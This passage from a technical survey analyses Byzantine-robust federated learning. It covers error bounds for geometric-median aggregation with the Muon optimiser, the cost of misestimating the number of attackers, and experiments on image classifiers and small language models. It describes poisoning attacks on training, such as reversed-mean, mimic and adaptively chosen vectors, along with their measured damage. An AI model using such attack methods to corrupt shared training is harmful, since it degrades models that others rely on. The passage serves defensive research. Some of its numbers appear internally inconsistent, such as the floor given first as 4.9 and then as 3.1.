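- The aggregation rule satisfies the unsquared robustness condition with constant $\kappa$.

With suitable step sizes and momentum, the smallest expected gradient length over $K$ rounds is at most $4\kappa\zeta$ plus terms that shrink at least as fast as $K^{-1/4}$. For the geometric median with three hostile participants out of 20, $\kappa=2.43$, so the part of the bound that does not shrink with more rounds is $9.7\,\zeta$.

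That floor can be halved to $4.9\,\zeta$. The proof measures disagreement among honest participants by the average distance between two of them, which it bounds by $2\zeta$, but the robustness condition uses the average distance from the mean, which is at most $\zeta$. Once momentum has removed the noise, the angle argument limits the aggregation error to $1.56\,\zeta$, and doubling this gives a floor of $3.1\,\zeta$.

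Malinovsky and colleagues extend the analysis to Muon, an optimiser that treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. Muon splits the momentum matrix into separate directions, whose strengths are the matrix's singular values, and sets all the strengths to one so that a single strong direction can't dominate the update. In this setting, the natural measure of a gradient's size is the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

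Their non-convex theorem assumes unbiased gradients with bounded variance and a smooth loss, with smoothness measured in norms that match Muon's updates. Honest gradients may differ from their mean by $B\lVert\nabla F\rVert+\zeta$ on average, so disagreement may grow with the gradient. The aggregate must lie within $A$ times the average distance between two honest vectors of the honest mean. If $4AB<1$, the average gradient norm falls towards a floor that includes the term

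$$\frac{4A\zeta}{1-4AB},$$

which no choice of step size or momentum can remove. For an exact geometric median in the nuclear norm with a hostile share of 20%, $A=8/3$. The theorem then requires $B<3/32$, and the floor is at least $10.7\,\zeta$.

A second theorem covers star-convex losses, whose graphs never rise above the straight line from any point on the graph to the minimum. It applies to training with weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly before each step. The model then approaches a neighbourhood of the minimum exponentially fast, with no upper limit on $B$. Both theorems have versions for the approximate matrix computation that Muon uses in practice.

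The experiments use a geometric median in Euclidean distance, but Malinovsky and colleagues don't claim the constant above for that median. An error measured in Euclidean distance can be larger in the nuclear norm by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, or 22.6 for a 512-by-512 matrix.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

Many robust rules require the server to estimate the number of attackers in advance. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when this estimate, $\hat f$, differs from the true number, $f$.

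Underestimating the number of attackers can remove all protection. For example, if two of ten participants are attackers and both send a huge number $T$, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end removes only one of the two. The other moves the average of the remaining eight values by about $T/8$.

Estimates that are too high reduce accuracy. The example with zeros and ones that limits $\kappa$ for a known number of attackers also works here. If $\hat f$ participants submit 1 and the rest submit 0, a rule that can withstand $\hat f$ attackers has to return 0, even if only $f$ of the zeros are hostile and the honest mean is $\hat f/(n-f)$. It follows that

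$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

Chen, Zhang and Huang show that a rule combining nearest-neighbour mixing with a selection method comes within a factor of 84 of this limit.

The lower bound also applies to the geometric median, even though the geometric median doesn't use an estimate. Because it withstands every minority, $\hat f$ in the bound equals the largest possible minority. The table shows the bounds on $\kappa$ for 20 participants.

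| Actual attackers | Lower bound, exact estimate | Lower bound, estimate of 6 | Lower bound, every minority | Geometric median, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

With a geometric median, the server doesn't need to estimate how many attackers there are, so it can't underestimate them, but it always accepts the drawbacks of preparing for the worst case. It does need an estimate if it adds mixing or bucketing. Among rules that withstand every minority, the geometric median is close to the best possible. When there are many participants and a share $a$ of them is hostile, its guarantee is at most $2(1-a)$ times the lower bound.

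The same trade-off applies to training with several local steps per round. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove upper and lower bounds on the training error, both proportional to $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. If the estimate $\hat f$ is too low, training can fail completely, even under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

### Performance on new data

The floors above apply to the loss on the honest participants' training data. Users care about performance on new data, which attackers can affect separately. One way to guarantee generalisation is to show that training is stable, meaning that replacing a single training example hardly changes the result. If the replacement never changes the loss on any example by more than $\varepsilon$, the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most $\varepsilon$.

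Byzantine participants can destroy this stability by reacting to the example. Suppose seven honest participants fit a single number, and their optima are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two Byzantine participants join them, and the server follows the median gradient. Training ends at 1 if the two always push upwards and at −1 if they always push downwards. If they choose the direction based on one example held by an honest participant, replacing that example can move the final model by 2, however many examples the participants hold.

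Participants that only poison their data are weaker than Byzantine participants if they choose the poisoned data before training, without seeing the honest data, and then follow the protocol. If each honest participant has 1,000 examples spread over a range of 10, replacing one example moves that participant's optimum by at most 0.01, so the median of nine optima also moves by at most 0.01. Byzantine participants can make the result 200 times as sensitive to that replacement in this example.

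When all honest participants draw from the same distribution, more data also helps against Byzantine participants. With $m$ examples each, the honest optima differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, which limits how far the attackers can move the median. This limit shrinks more slowly than the effect of replacing one example under fixed poisoned data, which shrinks like $1/m$. If training is unstable, the model may still do well on new data, but the guarantee based on stability no longer applies.

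### When the mean wins and when it fails

In 2019, Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on computer vision and natural language processing tasks, using linear models, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. They reported that RFA beat plain averaging when corruption was high and matched it when corruption was low.

Malinovsky and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in 2026. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The 25 simulated participants had very uneven shares of the classes, and five were hostile in the attacked runs. Each participant sent its momentum to the server, which averaged random pairs, applied an aggregation rule and took a Muon step. The rules compared included Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, which picks the submitted vector closest to its nearest neighbours.

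In one attack, the hostile participants sent the honest mean with its sign reversed. In another, they sent a tenth of that reversed mean. In the mimic attack, they copied an honest participant. The table gives the accuracy averaged over classes and five runs.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed mean | A tenth of the reversed mean | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
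| Geometric median | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Centred clipping | 76.3% | 69.6% | 81.8% | 73.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 46.7% |

The geometric median did better than the other robust rules in every column, but the plain mean did better still. These attacks could hardly hurt the mean. When 20% of participants send the reversed honest mean, the overall mean is $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times the honest one. This shortens the mean without changing its direction, and Muon ignores the length. To reverse the overall mean, the attackers have to send the reversed honest mean scaled up by a factor of more than four.

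Under a stronger attack the ranking reversed, and the geometric median did better than the mean. In each round the attackers prepared four candidate vectors, including five times the reversed mean, tested them on the server's geometric median and sent the most harmful one. With 20 honest participants and five attackers, accuracy with the mean fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, the same as guessing. With the geometric median it fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, which is better than the mean even though the attackers chose their vectors to harm the geometric median, but still too low to be much use. Attackers who tried more than four candidates might do more damage.

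The geometric median's advantage over the coordinate-wise median was even larger without averaging pairs. Under the reversed-mean attack, the geometric median reached 76.2% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 19.4%. Averaging in groups of four raised the geometric median's accuracy to 79.5%, but it can break the guarantee, because 25 vectors become only seven averages and five attackers could corrupt five of them. The improvement therefore depends on attacks that do little damage to a group average.

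### The effect of data, momentum and optimiser

Attacks did more harm when participants' data differed more, as expected from the error floors. With eight of 25 participants hostile and sending a tenth of the reversed mean, Malinovsky and colleagues measured accuracy for the geometric median of 69.1% when the class shares were very uneven, 86.9% when they were moderately uneven, and 90.1% when they were nearly even. Eight attackers can corrupt eight of the 13 group averages, so the median had no guarantee in any of these runs.

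Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on one class. In one attack, five hostile participants shifted every coordinate of the honest participants' mean in the direction opposite to its sign, by an amount that depended on the spread among honest participants. Average accuracy was 74.0% under this attack, but accuracy on the worst class fell to 25.1%, from 72.4% without an attack.

Under the same attack, momentum worked best with an intermediate memory length. Accuracy was 51.0% for $\beta=0.03$, 74.0% for 0.1, 82.7% for 0.3 and 73.4% without momentum. A longer memory, meaning a smaller $\beta$, removes more noise but also keeps old gradients that no longer fit the current model. In the theory, a smaller $\beta$ likewise lowers the noise terms and raises the error from outdated gradients.

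In the milder tests, the choice of optimiser mattered more than whether the mean or the geometric median was used. Without attackers, the geometric median reached 88.0% with Muon but only 39.8% with ordinary gradient steps, close to the mean's 40.6% with the same steps. Part of Muon's advantage may come from the 500-round limit, which favours an optimiser that learns quickly.

Fixed-length steps also helped in experiments by Bolatov and colleagues. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 20 participants, three of them hostile, and sorted the data so that each participant had examples of only a few digits. When the hostile participants reversed their gradients, fixed-length steps reached about 86% accuracy with all three robust rules tested. Ordinary momentum reached 76.5% to 78.8% with a constant step size and about 82% with a decreasing one. When they used false labels instead,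 the optimisers performed about equally well. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before every rule, which probably explains why the rules differed so little. Malinovsky and colleagues also found that mixing made the geometric and coordinate-wise medians almost indistinguishable.

### Language models

Both 2026 papers include language models, though tiny ones by commercial standards. Bolatov and colleagues trained a model with 0.4 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare, again with three hostile participants out of 20. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions and equals 1 for perfect ones. Across three attacks, fixed-length steps gave perplexities of 10.1 to 10.6 with the geometric median, 10.3 to 10.7 with Krum and 10.1 to 10.7 with the coordinate-wise median. These differences are too small to show which method is best.

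Malinovsky and colleagues trained a model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Seven honest participants and two others sent vectors to a server that used the geometric median without bucketing. The model predicted one byte of text at a time, so its perplexities aren't comparable with those for Shakespeare. The table shows results on stories set aside for testing.

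| Optimiser | No attack | Shift against the honest mean | Five times the reversed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.876 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.358 | 2.315 |
| Ordinary gradient steps | 5.038 | 7.034 | 8.035 |

With Muon or AdamW (which adapts the step size for each parameter), the attacks did little harm even though two of the nine senders were hostile. The test compared only optimisers, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the geometric median. Sending five times the reversed mean would have reversed the direction of a plain average, since $(7-2\cdot5)/9$ is negative, but the shift attack might have done less damage.
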